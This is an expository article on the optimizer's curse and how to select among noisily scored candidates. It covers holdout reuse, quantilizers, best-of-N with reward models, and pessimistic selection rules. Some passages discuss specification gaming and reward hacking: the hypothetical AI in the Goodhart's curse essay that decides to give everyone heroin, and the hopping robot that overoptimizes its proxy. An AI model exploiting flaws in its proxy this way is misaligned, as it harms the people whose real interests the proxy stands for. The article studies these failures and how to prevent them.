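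Reserving some measurements for a fresh estimate of the winner only slightly lowers the winner's average true value. If the analyst searches 13 candidates with 900 measurements and uses the last 100 on the winner, that average is 1.07, compared with 1.10 when all 1,000 go to the search, and the fresh estimate has a standard error of 1. Spreading the search measurements evenly wastes some on candidates that are clearly behind, so a search that drops those early and re-tests the leaders can do better.

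### How language models divide the budget

In their preprint *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026), who both work at the company Xstendyl, tested whether language models make this trade-off well. They introduced a simulated laboratory called Wellocate, where a candidate is a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet, which makes 160,000 candidates. The model gets 15 rounds of four measurements each. A reading equals the candidate's true value plus an error of about 7.3% of that value, and about 15% of orders fail and return nothing. Only the top 7% of candidates work. The simulator rejects orders for the others, and the model loses a measurement after too many rejections in a row. At the end, the model nominates one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value.

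One set of true values, called the grid, comes from a computer-generated formula. Two others, GB1 and PhoQ, come from published experiments on real proteins, with the letters scrambled so that no model can answer from memory. The best candidate in every set has a true value of 8.76, and the search on the grid starts from one worth 6.87.

Karim and Keon ran five language models with no tools and no memory beyond the list of past readings. For comparison, they wrote three simple rules:

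- The guessing rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and fills the other slots with untried candidates that differ from it by one letter.
- The informed rule does the same but knows which candidates work.
- The model-guided rule estimates how much each letter adds to a candidate's value, tries the candidates that this estimate ranks highest, and spends its last three rounds re-testing its top four.

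Regret is the sum of two losses. Exploration loss is how far the best candidate measured falls short of the best that exists, and selection loss is how far the final pick falls short of the best candidate measured. The table shows the results on the grid.

| Searcher | Slots spent re-testing | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
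| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 23.8% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

The model-guided rule re-tested 37.6% of the time and reached 7.93, while the informed rule reached 8.00. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 chose well among the candidates they measured but measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but then lost value by picking candidates that had lucky readings. Its final pick had only one reading in 78% of campaigns, compared with 2% for the guessing rule.

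The gaps on the grid were at most 0.25. They were much larger on GB1, where DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried 3.9. Their final picks were worth 0.84 and 1.12, while the guessing rule's pick was worth 6.09.

Re-testing helps more when the top candidates are close together relative to the noise. On the grid, the ten best lie within 0.32 noise standard deviations of the top, so a single reading often puts them in the wrong order. On GB1 and PhoQ they are spread over 2.95 and 6.80 standard deviations, and the guessing rule did best with no re-tests. Re-testing began to help only when Karim and Keon raised the noise to about eight times its normal level on GB1 and four times on PhoQ.

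Caution about noise explains only part of the heavy re-testing. When the simulator returned exact readings and the models weren't told, the three that re-tested heavily still used between 52% and 98% of their slots on repeats, counting from the first repeat they saw. Giving them a summary of each candidate's readings changed their re-testing by less than five percentage points. Giving them a list of ten promising untried candidates cut re-testing by 18 to 31 points on the grid, and on GB1 it raised the final picks of two of the models by more than three units. The models seem to have re-tested mostly because they ran short of new candidates.

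Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem, finishing each grid campaign with dozens of candidates measured once. Karim and Keon replayed those campaigns and used the last round to re-test the three leading candidates, but this recovered only about 23% of the model's selection loss because four slots can check only a few of the candidates.

The comparison somewhat favours the guessing and informed rules, because Karim and Keon chose each rule's number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best on each set of values. Three of the five models ran with reasoning switched off. Too little re-testing hurt only one model on one set of values. Agents with tools or planning might divide the budget differently.

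### How reuse spoils a holdout

A holdout stays fresh only until someone acts on its result. If the analyst sees a disappointing score, changes the candidate and tests again on the same holdout, that holdout has become part of the selection. The same happens in a self-improvement loop that confirms every change on one test set.

Using holdout scores to build a new program can inflate the result far more than using them to choose from a fixed list. Suppose a holdout has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with random answers, so no program's true accuracy can exceed 50%. An analyst submits 400 programs that guess at random, and the best scores about 51.5%. The analyst then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and combines all 400 by majority vote. The combination scores about 56% on the holdout but still 50% on new questions, because each program's score contains a little information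 about the holdout answers and the vote combines it. With 100,000 programs, the vote scores about 99% on the holdout.

In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on machine learning competitions and proposed a defence called the Ladder. The organizer publishes only the best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step. With a step of 5 percentage points, the score can improve at most 20 times. A competitor learns only when the score improved and to what value, so k submissions allow roughly (20k)^20 different histories. The logarithm of that number, 20 × log(20k), is small enough for a union bound over every submission that any history could produce.

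For 100,000 submissions, 10,000 questions and delta = 0.05, this calculation puts the published score within about 17 points of the truth. This guarantee is loose, but random guessing can no longer reach 99%. With the best step size, the error shrinks like the cube root of log(kn)/n, where n is the number of questions. For a list of submissions fixed in advance, it shrinks faster, like a square root.

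Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general reusable holdout in the same year. The analyst works freely on training data and asks the holdout's keeper to check each result. If the training and holdout values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the keeper returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, the keeper returns the holdout value with noise added and counts the disagreement against the analyst's limit. Blanc (2024) notes in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that methods of this type can answer exponentially many checks, as long as nearly all the claims are true.

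Blanc's method gets its noise from random sampling. To estimate the average of values between 0 and 1, the keeper draws k observations at random from the holdout, turns each into a yes vote with probability equal to its value and a no vote otherwise, and reports the share of yes votes. Blanc proves that after T questions, the answers carry at most 4Tk/n of information about a holdout of n observations.

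Suppose n is 100,000 and the analyst asks 1,000 questions with 1,000 votes each. The information is at most 40, so Russo and Zou's bound limits the average overstatement to 1.4 percentage points. Each answer also has a random error with a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points. Splitting the data into a fresh batch of 100 observations for each question would raise that standard deviation to as much as 5 points. For a given accuracy, the data required grows in proportion to T with fresh batches, but to about √T with Blanc's method.

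Significance tests need a separate correction. In *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) measure how much more likely any data set can become once someone knows which test the analyst chose. If that factor is at most 2^k, the analyst can keep the false positive rate at or below 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.05/2^k, which is about 0.00005 for k = 10. They prove that the factor stays limited when the observations are independent and the selection procedure is differentially private, meaning that changing one observation barely changes the probability of any result.

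### When the second estimate repeats the first mistake

Measuring the winner again on fresh data removes only the bias caused by errors that change from one measurement to the next. Some errors recur every time a candidate is measured, such as when a flaw in the test happens to favour it. If these make up half of each candidate's error variance in the pool where s = e = 1, the second measurement still overstates the winner, and by more in a wider search. The average overstatement is 0.89 for the winner among 100 candidates and 1.72 for the winner among a million.

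Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found this problem in research on policies that assign treatments, prices or places to individuals. Researchers in this field often fit a model that predicts the outcomes missing from historical data, then use it both to choose a policy and to estimate that policy's benefit. Of 55 such papers that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies with a model, and 35 of those used the same model they had used to choose the policy.

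An evaluation model trained on separate data can make the same mistake as the model that picked the winner, so using one is not equivalent to sample splitting. In one example, the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose and then falls to zero at the maximum dose. Suppose the benefit peaks at 1, at 99% of the maximum dose. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data from random doses, has a typical error of only 0.06. But it predicts a benefit of 0.995 at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero, so the optimizer picks that dose. A line fitted to the other half of the data gives the same prediction.

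A richer model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Their other example has two locations, A and B, and an outcome that depends only on a personal characteristic x, with a true slope of b. Past officials sent almost everyone to B, so the data contain little evidence on whether x matters in both locations or only in B. Ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to make estimates stable, splits the slope evenly between those two explanations. The model then predicts that people with negative x would do better in A. The predicted gain averages about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero. This happens even though the model family includes the truth, the predictions are accurate on past data, and models trained on separate samples agree.

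Bastani and colleagues then simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations, using published statistics about real refugees. Employment depended on the person and the location but not on the match between them, so no assignment that filled the available places could raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 refugees and assigned 1,000 others. Evaluation by model showed gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies of real refugees. Re-evaluating with models trained on resampled data didn't reduce the false gain for one type of model, reduced it for another and nearly removed it for a third. In other versions of the simulation, the third type still had large errors.

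The simulation doesn't show that the published policies fail, and the original researchers have since responded to the criticism with estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes. The simulation also isn't evidence against splitting the data when the held-out outcomes are real. If the old assignment probabilities are known, the analyst can reweight those outcomes as described earlier and get an unbiased estimate for the new policy. Adding a model to reduce the noise is also safe, as long as the analyst corrects its predictions with the reweighted differences between actual and predicted outcomes. In the refugee simulation, however, the reweighted estimates were unbiased but too noisy to be conclusive, because the new policy rarely sent people where they had actually gone. Many studies with enough data to fit a convincing model have too little to check the policy it recommends.

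### Choosing a policy that can pass the test

A policy is more likely to pass a noisy holdout test if it is chosen with that test in mind. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes a method that trades off the expected improvement over the old policy against the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its reweighted estimate. The analyst predicts outcomes from training data, calculates the policies that offer the best combinations of the two, picks one, and tests it on held-out outcomes.

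With one treatment and a control, the method shifts each person's old probability of treatment in proportion to τ/η, stopping at zero or one. Here τ is the predicted effect on that person and η is the variance of its reweighted estimate. In a simple case from the paper's analysis, a trial assigned two patients to treatment or control at random. The treatment helps both equally, but one patient's outcomes are ten times as noisy as the other's. Treating both gives an expected z-score of 2.0. Treating the predictable patient and leaving the other's probability almost unchanged raises the expected z-score to 10.0, but gives only about half the improvement.

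Bastani and colleagues tried the method on a trial in which a pharmacy chain sent 22 different text messages, or none, to encourage flu vaccination. They trained on 474,667 patients and held out 203,429. Choosing the best predicted message for each patient had a predicted increase of 20% in the vaccination rate. On the held-out patients, the increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. That policy gave each patient one fixed message, so it matched what the trial had done for only about 4.5% of patients. A policy from the new method also showed an increase of about 3.5%, but with a smaller standard error, and it passed a test at the 95% level. Another policy from the method, which randomized every patient's message and stayed much closer to the original trial, passed at the 99% level with about half the increase.

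They appear to have chosen these two policies by their test results, so the stated confidence levels may be too high. They themselves advise choosing one policy before looking at the held-out outcomes. The model's predictions for the new policies were also far too optimistic. But in a refugee simulation where assignment made no difference, none of the new policies passed the test.

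## Limit how hard the search selects

Measuring the winner again doesn't help when every measurement repeats the same mistake, which is common when the score is a proxy, an indirect measure of true value. Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to choose among answers. If the reward model overrates a certain format, it does so every time. The remedies described so far all need some description of the errors or some clean data, and an analyst may have neither for the odd candidates that turn up only in a wide search. The analyst can instead leave the scores alone and choose less aggressively.

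### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For instance, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made line counts a worse guide to productivity.

The essay *Goodhart's Curse* argues that options with the highest proxy scores tend to be ones whose proxy score exceeds their true value. A stronger search covers more options, so it finds rarer and smaller flaws in the proxy. In one example, five actions are worth $10 each and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2, while five others lose $20 each and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Picking the highest estimate selects a losing action about 90% of the time.

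An analyst who knew both standard deviations could correct for this, but any correction may have flaws, and a wide search will find those too. The essay applies this to an AI system that avoids actions when it is unsure what people value. Suppose its designers define human values as whatever human brains most want. The system is cautious while it knows little about brains, but once it has studied them, it concludes that it should give everyone heroin. The definition was always wrong, and only the system's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the mistake.

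The essay concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. If the proxy and the true value have a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice. This matches the earlier pool with s = e = 1, where the winner's true value kept rising with N. Searching less hard helps only if some rare candidates have a very high score but a low true value. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases, in which optimizing a proxy past a critical point lowers true performance.

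### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit selection called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution D, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from the actions it kept, in proportion to D. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that has any probability under D.

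Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the amount by which its proxy score overstates its true value, and suppose that this is never negative. The quantilizer chooses an action in the top fraction with probability D(a)/q and never chooses one below it. An action on the boundary falls in between. So no action's probability exceeds D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

average hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (average hidden cost of the base distribution) / q.

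The cost is therefore at most 10 times the base cost at q = 0.1 and at most 100 times at q = 0.01. The proof assumes nothing about how the costs are distributed or how many actions there are, so the bound holds even in the worst case for Goodhart's curse, where all the hidden cost lies among the highest-scoring actions.

Suppose that one in 10,000 candidates in the pool with s = e = 1 always gets a top score because of a flaw in the measure, but has a true value of −10.

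| Rule | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | −5.3 |
| Best of 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | −10.0 |
| Random pick from the top 1% of a very large pool | 1% | 1.8 |

A thousand ordinary candidates would probably include no exploit, so an analyst who used them to estimate how reliable the scores are would have no warning that exploits exist.

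Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no rule has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, that action might carry all the hidden cost. Among rules that respect this limit, the quantilizer has the highest average score because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. The argument also counts against the common compromise of subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the score and then picking the action with the highest total. That action may be extremely rare in the base distribution, so its hidden cost has no useful limit.

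The limit on a quantilizer's average hidden cost depends on hidden costs never being negative. Suppose the base distribution has an average hidden cost of k, but some actions are better than their scores by up to b. In that average, benefits among the lower-scoring actions can offset up to (1 − q)b of extra cost among the top ones, so the quantilizer's average cost can reach (k + (1 − q)b)/q. With k = b = 1 and q = 0.01, that is 199, compared with 100 when no hidden costs are negative. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and hidden costs both have no limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If the costs have a limit but the benefits don't, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

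Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, with its average forward lean as the proxy. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. They beat the maximizing agent on all three tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and a trained network can fall short of the guarantee because it only approximates the quantilizer.

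### A bound set by the fraction

For ordinary measurement error, the fraction selected also limits the optimizer's curse. Russo and Zou consider an analyst who ranks m estimates and picks one at random from the top m₀. With identical candidates, the choice has entropy log m before the analyst sees the estimates and log m₀ afterward, so the mutual information in their earlier bound is log(m/m₀). The bound becomes

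average overstatement ≤ σ√(2 log(m/m₀)),

where σ is the standard deviation of each estimate's error. If the true values differ, the entropy of the choice can't exceed log m, so the bound still holds under the same conditions as before.

The formula depends only on the ratio m/m₀, so picking at random from the top 1% gives a limit of 3.03σ on the overstatement whether the analyst scored 100 candidates or a billion. For a long list of identical candidates with independent normal errors, the actual overstatement is 2.67σ.

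### Best-of-N as a setting of selection pressure

Best-of-N draws N outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest score. It is a common way to improve a language model's answers without further training, and it limits selection too. It can return only an output it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given output in N attempts is at most N times the chance of drawing it in one. The average hidden cost is therefore at most N times the base model's, the same guarantee as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

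KL divergence gives a finer measure of how far best-of-N moves from the base model. Give each possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's outputs that score lower. If no output is likely enough to turn up twice, u is uniform for a single draw. The highest of N draws has density N × u^(N−1), so the divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives

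KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long used as an exact result, is only an upper limit. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62 at N = 100 and keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to include repeats. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 100 is at most 0.02.

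Limiting the KL divergence can also limit the average error. If the proxy's errors on the base model's outputs average zero and have normal-like tails with standard deviation e, the inequality behind the PAC-Bayes bound shows that the average overstatement is at most e√(2 × KL divergence). With heavier tails, limiting the divergence may not limit the error. The table compares the bound with the exact value when all outputs have equal true value and the errors are normal.

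| N | Largest KL divergence | Bound on overstatement, in units of e | Exact overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

So N controls both how strongly the procedure selects and how much computation it uses. Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 91% at N = 10, and raising N from 100 to 1,000 increases it only from 99.0% to 99.9%.

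### Separating selection from computation

In best-of-N, N sets both how many outputs the search draws and how hard it selects among them, so drawing more outputs to find a good one also increases the risk of choosing a bad output with an inflated score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this trade-off and proposes a method with separate settings for drawing and selecting.

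Suppose we know ε², the reward model's average squared error over the base model's outputs, and assume nothing else about the errors. For any way of choosing outputs, let C be the average, over the base model's outputs, of the squared ratio between an output's new probability and its base probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error after selection is at most √(C × ε²). For a quantilizer, C is 1/q. For best-of-N, C is at most N²/(2N − 1), about N/2, so the error limit grows like √N. This is faster than √(log N) because the limit assumes nothing about the tails of the error distribution.

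Suppose the aim is to do as well as some better policy whose own value of C is C*. Leaving out constant factors, and with scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most

C* log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²).

The first term falls as N grows, because good outputs are more likely to be among the draws. The second rises, because the chosen output's score is more likely to be inflated. At the best N, the regret is of order ε^(2/3). In some constructed cases best-of-N can do no better than this, and in others its regret does grow like √N.

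InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, gives each output a probability equal to its base probability multiplied by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ. The user sets β, and λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose four outputs are equally likely and score 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. With β = 0.5, λ is 0.1 and the four probabilities are 0, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.7 and the probabilities are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Best-of-N would return the top-scoring output almost every time once N is large, but InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.1 keeps its probability at 0.75 however many outputs the user draws.

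The computer can't list every possible output, so it first draws N of them to estimate λ. It then draws up to N more, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. If it rejects them all, it returns one more draw.

With the best β, the regret is at most about √(C* × ε²). Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better than a constant multiple of this. If C* = 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.04, compared with about 0.19 for best-of-N at its best setting of roughly 380 draws, again leaving out constants. The new method needs about 4,000 draws to reach its bound. For a fixed β, the guarantee also holds for every larger N. Performance can still decline as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

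The best β depends on ε and C*, which users rarely know, so they still have to tune β on examples with known answers. But they no longer have to guess the value of N at which best-of-N starts to do harm, which may differ for every prompt. Some methods already choose N for each prompt, but not to prevent this harm. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) draw a second batch when the expected gain in reward score outweighs the extra computation and delay. This reduces waste, but it assumes that the reward score measures quality.

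### The value that a limit gives up

Limiting selection loses value when the errors are well behaved. In the pool with s = e = 1, the candidate with the highest estimate out of a million is worth 3.44 on average, while a random pick from the top 1% is worth 1.88. An analyst who knows that the errors are normal therefore has no reason to limit selection.

Selection should be limited because the risk can grow much faster than the gain. In the same pool, cutting q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average true value from 1.88 to 2.80 if there are no hidden costs, but it also raises the limit on hidden cost from 100 times the base cost to 10,000 times. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is 0.001, the guaranteed value falls from 1.78 to −7.2. *When to use quantilization* argues more generally that full optimization has the best guarantee only if the proxy score rises faster than 1/q as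 q shrinks. That would require an infinite average score under the base distribution.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, raise the same objection to Huang and colleagues' method. They consider it too conservative in practice because it discourages every move away from the base model equally, including moves toward outputs that are unusual and good. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each output's score, using a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical outputs. The network's prediction error on a new output measures how unusual that output is.

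In their test on grade-school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 512 answers by reward score gave 71.5% accuracy, and subtracting the penalty raised this to 81.1%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1%, so including the reward score apparently made selection worse there. The theoretical guarantee covers only a simplified linear setting. The method also goes back to correcting estimates, so the argument from Goodhart's curse applies to it. A wide enough search may find an output that the small network scores as typical but the reward model still overrates.

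### Whether the base distribution deserves trust

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe its base distribution is. If ordinary behavior is harmful one time in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could be harmful every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and works badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

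*When to use quantilization* replies that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if hidden costs could lie anywhere, they could defeat any strategy. The assumption is also fairly modest, since it requires only that the base distribution rarely produce very costly actions, even if most of its actions aren't good. A designer can check this by examining random draws, which no search has selected.

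But such checks need a lot of data. If 3,000 random outputs contain no serious failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the base rate is below 0.1%. At q = 0.01, that guarantees only that the failure rate after selection is below 10%. Guaranteeing a rate below 0.1% would take about 300,000 random outputs with no serious failure.

### Averages and single disasters

The limit of 1/q applies to the probability of every event as well as to the average cost, so it also limits the risk of a single disastrous choice. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. A designer who can tolerate a probability r for a disaster with base probability p should therefore set q no lower than p/r. Similarly, if the base distribution almost never satisfies the goal by building a more aggressive optimizer, a quantilizer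 rarely will.

Repetition weakens this protection. Over 10,000 independent actions, a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each time gives a 63% chance of at least one, compared with 1% under the base distribution. The protection weakens further when the harm depends on a combination of actions. Quantilizing ten successive decisions at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing once over complete ten-step plans limits the factor to 10 but selects much less strongly.

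If each step's hidden cost is separate from the others, the designer can quantilize every step and keep the total cost within 1/q times the base total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes an assumption of this kind to extend the method to Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. A series of unrelated customer replies might satisfy the assumption, but a long engineering project probably would not, because early mistakes can make later steps more dangerous.

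## Does a penalty change the choice or only the forecast?

Unlike a quantilizer, a pessimism penalty often doesn't change which candidate a search returns, because it can lower every score by the same amount. How evenly the analyst has measured the candidates mainly determines whether a wider search calls for a different choice or only a lower forecast for the same one.

### Equal penalties

When every candidate has the same number of observations and the same noise, the union-bound penalty leaves their order unchanged, whether the analyst compared ten or a million. Shrinkage with one prior for all candidates also preserves the order, since the posterior mean rises with the score whenever the reliability is above zero. Analysts who use raw scores, shrinkage or the penalty will therefore all pick the same candidate and have the same regret, differing only in the value they forecast for it.

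Many searches are like this. A drug screen may test each compound once with the same instrument, and best-of-N scores each answer once with the same reward model. A deduction calculated from N alone can't change which answer best-of-N returns, but a penalty based on each candidate's own sample variance can.

Equal penalties do affect the comparison with a default. In the pool with s = e = 1 and a default worth 1, the Bayesian replaces the default whenever the winner scores above 2, however wide the search. An analyst who uses the union bound with delta = 0.05 requires a score above 4.90 after a search of 100 and above 6.80 after a search of a million. The winner exceeds the required score in only 2.6% of searches of 100 and about 53% of searches of a million, although in both cases it is worth more than the default on average.

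### When breadth changes the winner

Breadth can change the choice when some candidates have much more data than others. Suppose candidate A has an estimate of 0.30 from 400 observations, candidate B has 0.90 from 25, and each observation has noise with standard deviation 1. The standard errors are 0.05 and 0.20. With delta = 0.05, the lower confidence bounds are:

| N | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B | Choice |
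|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | B |
| 150 | 0.10 | 0.10 | about equal |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | −0.09 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | −0.26 | A |

The reversal makes sense if most candidates are worthless. Among ten worthless candidates with 25 observations each, the highest estimate averages 0.31, so B's 0.90 stands out. Among a million, the highest averages 0.97, so luck alone could easily produce B's score.

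The choice switches away from B when √(2 log(N/delta)) exceeds B's lead divided by the difference in standard errors. That ratio is 0.60/0.15 = 4, so the switch happens at N = 0.05 × e⁸, or about 150. Small changes in the scores move this point a long way. If B had scored 1.20, the ratio would be 6 and the switch would happen at about 3.3 million. Going from ten candidates to a million changes the choice only if B's score is between 0.79 and 1.17.

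The switch also depends on choices unrelated to the breadth of the search. Using the exact penalty for independent normal errors moves it from 150 candidates to about 1,600. An analyst who compares ten candidates and wants a failure rate of 1 in 300 gets the same penalty as one who compares 150 and accepts a failure rate of 1 in 20 (delta = 0.05).

The reversal is odd because the scores of 999,998 unrelated candidates shouldn't affect whether A or B ranks higher. They don't for a Bayesian who knows the prior. If the prior mean is zero, that analyst prefers B at any breadth, as long as s is above about 0.13. The ranking can reverse for a hierarchical analyst, who learns the prior from the scores. If B has the highest score of a million candidates with 25 observations each, the scores vary no more than noise alone would make them, and B's forecast falls to the pool's average. But if the scores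 show large real differences, the hierarchical analyst keeps B ahead of A, while the pessimist still puts A first.

### A case for no rule in particular

Xiao and colleagues studied how to choose among candidates without a prior when the amounts of data are fixed and uneven. They assumed that true values lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. They considered rules that add α/√n to the estimate of a candidate with n observations and pick the highest total. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, α = 0 leaves the raw estimates unchanged, and a positive α makes the rule optimistic, so it favours candidates that might turn out to be excellent.

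They began with a limit on every possible rule. Sort the candidates from the fewest observations to the most, and let n_m be the number for the m-th. Then the worst-case regret is at least a constant times the largest value, over all m, of

√(max(1, log m) / n_m).

The proof places one candidate worth Δ among m − 1 worthless ones. The good candidate's estimate falls below Δ half the time. If a worthless candidate with at least as much data then scores above Δ, even the best rule picks wrongly. The proof sets Δ so that each worthless candidate has roughly a 1 in 2m chance of scoring above it, which puts Δ at about 2.6 standard errors for 100 equally measured candidates and 4.9 for a million. Even the best rule then has an expected loss of at least Δ/40.

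The logarithm here measures how hard the choice is, not how much to deduct. With equal data, no deduction of this kind affects the choice, and the regret still contains √(log m). With unequal data, a wider search may not raise the limit. If one candidate has 25 observations and 99 others have 10,000 each, the formula gives 0.20 for the first candidate alone and 0.02 for all 100, so the first candidate sets the limit.

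Xiao and colleagues then proved that pessimists, optimists and analysts who trust raw estimates all come close to this limit, provided that the absolute value of α is at most √(2 log(N/delta)). With probability 1 − delta, every estimate lies within √(2 log(N/delta)) standard errors of the true value. Adding or subtracting up to the same amount leaves each total within twice that distance of the true value. Since the chosen candidate has the highest total, its regret is at most four times the union-bound penalty for the candidate with the least data. The proof doesn't depend on the sign of α, so an analyst could be optimistic about some candidates and pessimistic about others. The guarantee is loose, since with ten candidates and delta = 0.05, the least-measured one needs about 170 observations before the bound falls below 1, the largest regret possible.

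Which rule does well depends on which candidates have plenty of data. The pessimist does well if at least one good candidate has plenty of data. The optimist does well if, for some good candidate, all the worse ones have plenty of data. An analyst who trusts raw estimates is sure to do well only when a good candidate and all the worse ones have plenty of data.

Simulations with 100 candidates, whose true values were spread evenly from about 0 to 1, confirmed this. The pessimist had the lowest regret in two simulations where one candidate, either the best or the tenth-best, got 30% of the observations and the others shared the rest equally. The optimist had the lowest regret in two others, where either the best candidate or the ten best got only a tiny share. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

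The pessimist tends to do better in wide searches. With two unequally measured candidates, the pessimist and the optimist each did better in half of the simulated cases. When a random half or quarter of a longer list got far more data than the rest, the pessimist's share of wins quickly approached 100% as the list grew. This is because the pessimist's regret bound is better unless the well-measured candidates are exactly the worst ones. If five of ten candidates are well measured, only one of the 252 possible groups of five meets that condition.

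The argument assumes that the amount of data is unrelated to true value. An old system usually collects more data on options it considered good, which strengthens the case for a penalty. But if engineers generate new designs to improve on old ones, the best candidates may be those with little data.

### A criterion that favours pessimism

Because worst-case performance doesn't distinguish the rules, Xiao and colleagues tried comparing each rule, case by case, with the best that any reasonable rule could do there. They proved that no rule stays within a constant factor of that benchmark.

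The theorem is about ratios, so this is less damaging than it sounds. In the theorem's construction, with two candidates whose true values are 1 and 0 and 100 observations of each, an even-handed rule picks the worse one less than once in a trillion times. Leaning toward the better candidate by two standard errors makes that mistake tens of thousands of times rarer still, but nobody would notice the difference.

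Their weighted criterion compares a rule's regret with the error in estimating the best candidate's value when it is known which candidate is best. By this standard the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, because its regret exceeds that error by at most a factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the total number of observations. In some sequences of cases, the regret of the other two rules exceeds the error by a factor that grows without limit relative to the pessimistic rule's. The result follows the same logic as the earlier guarantee that a pessimistic rule's regret is at most twice the best candidate's penalty.

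The criterion gives less weight to a large regret when the best candidate has little data, which is where a pessimistic rule does badly. It therefore favours pessimism partly because of how it is defined, and the paper acknowledges this by calling the result only a characterization of pessimism.

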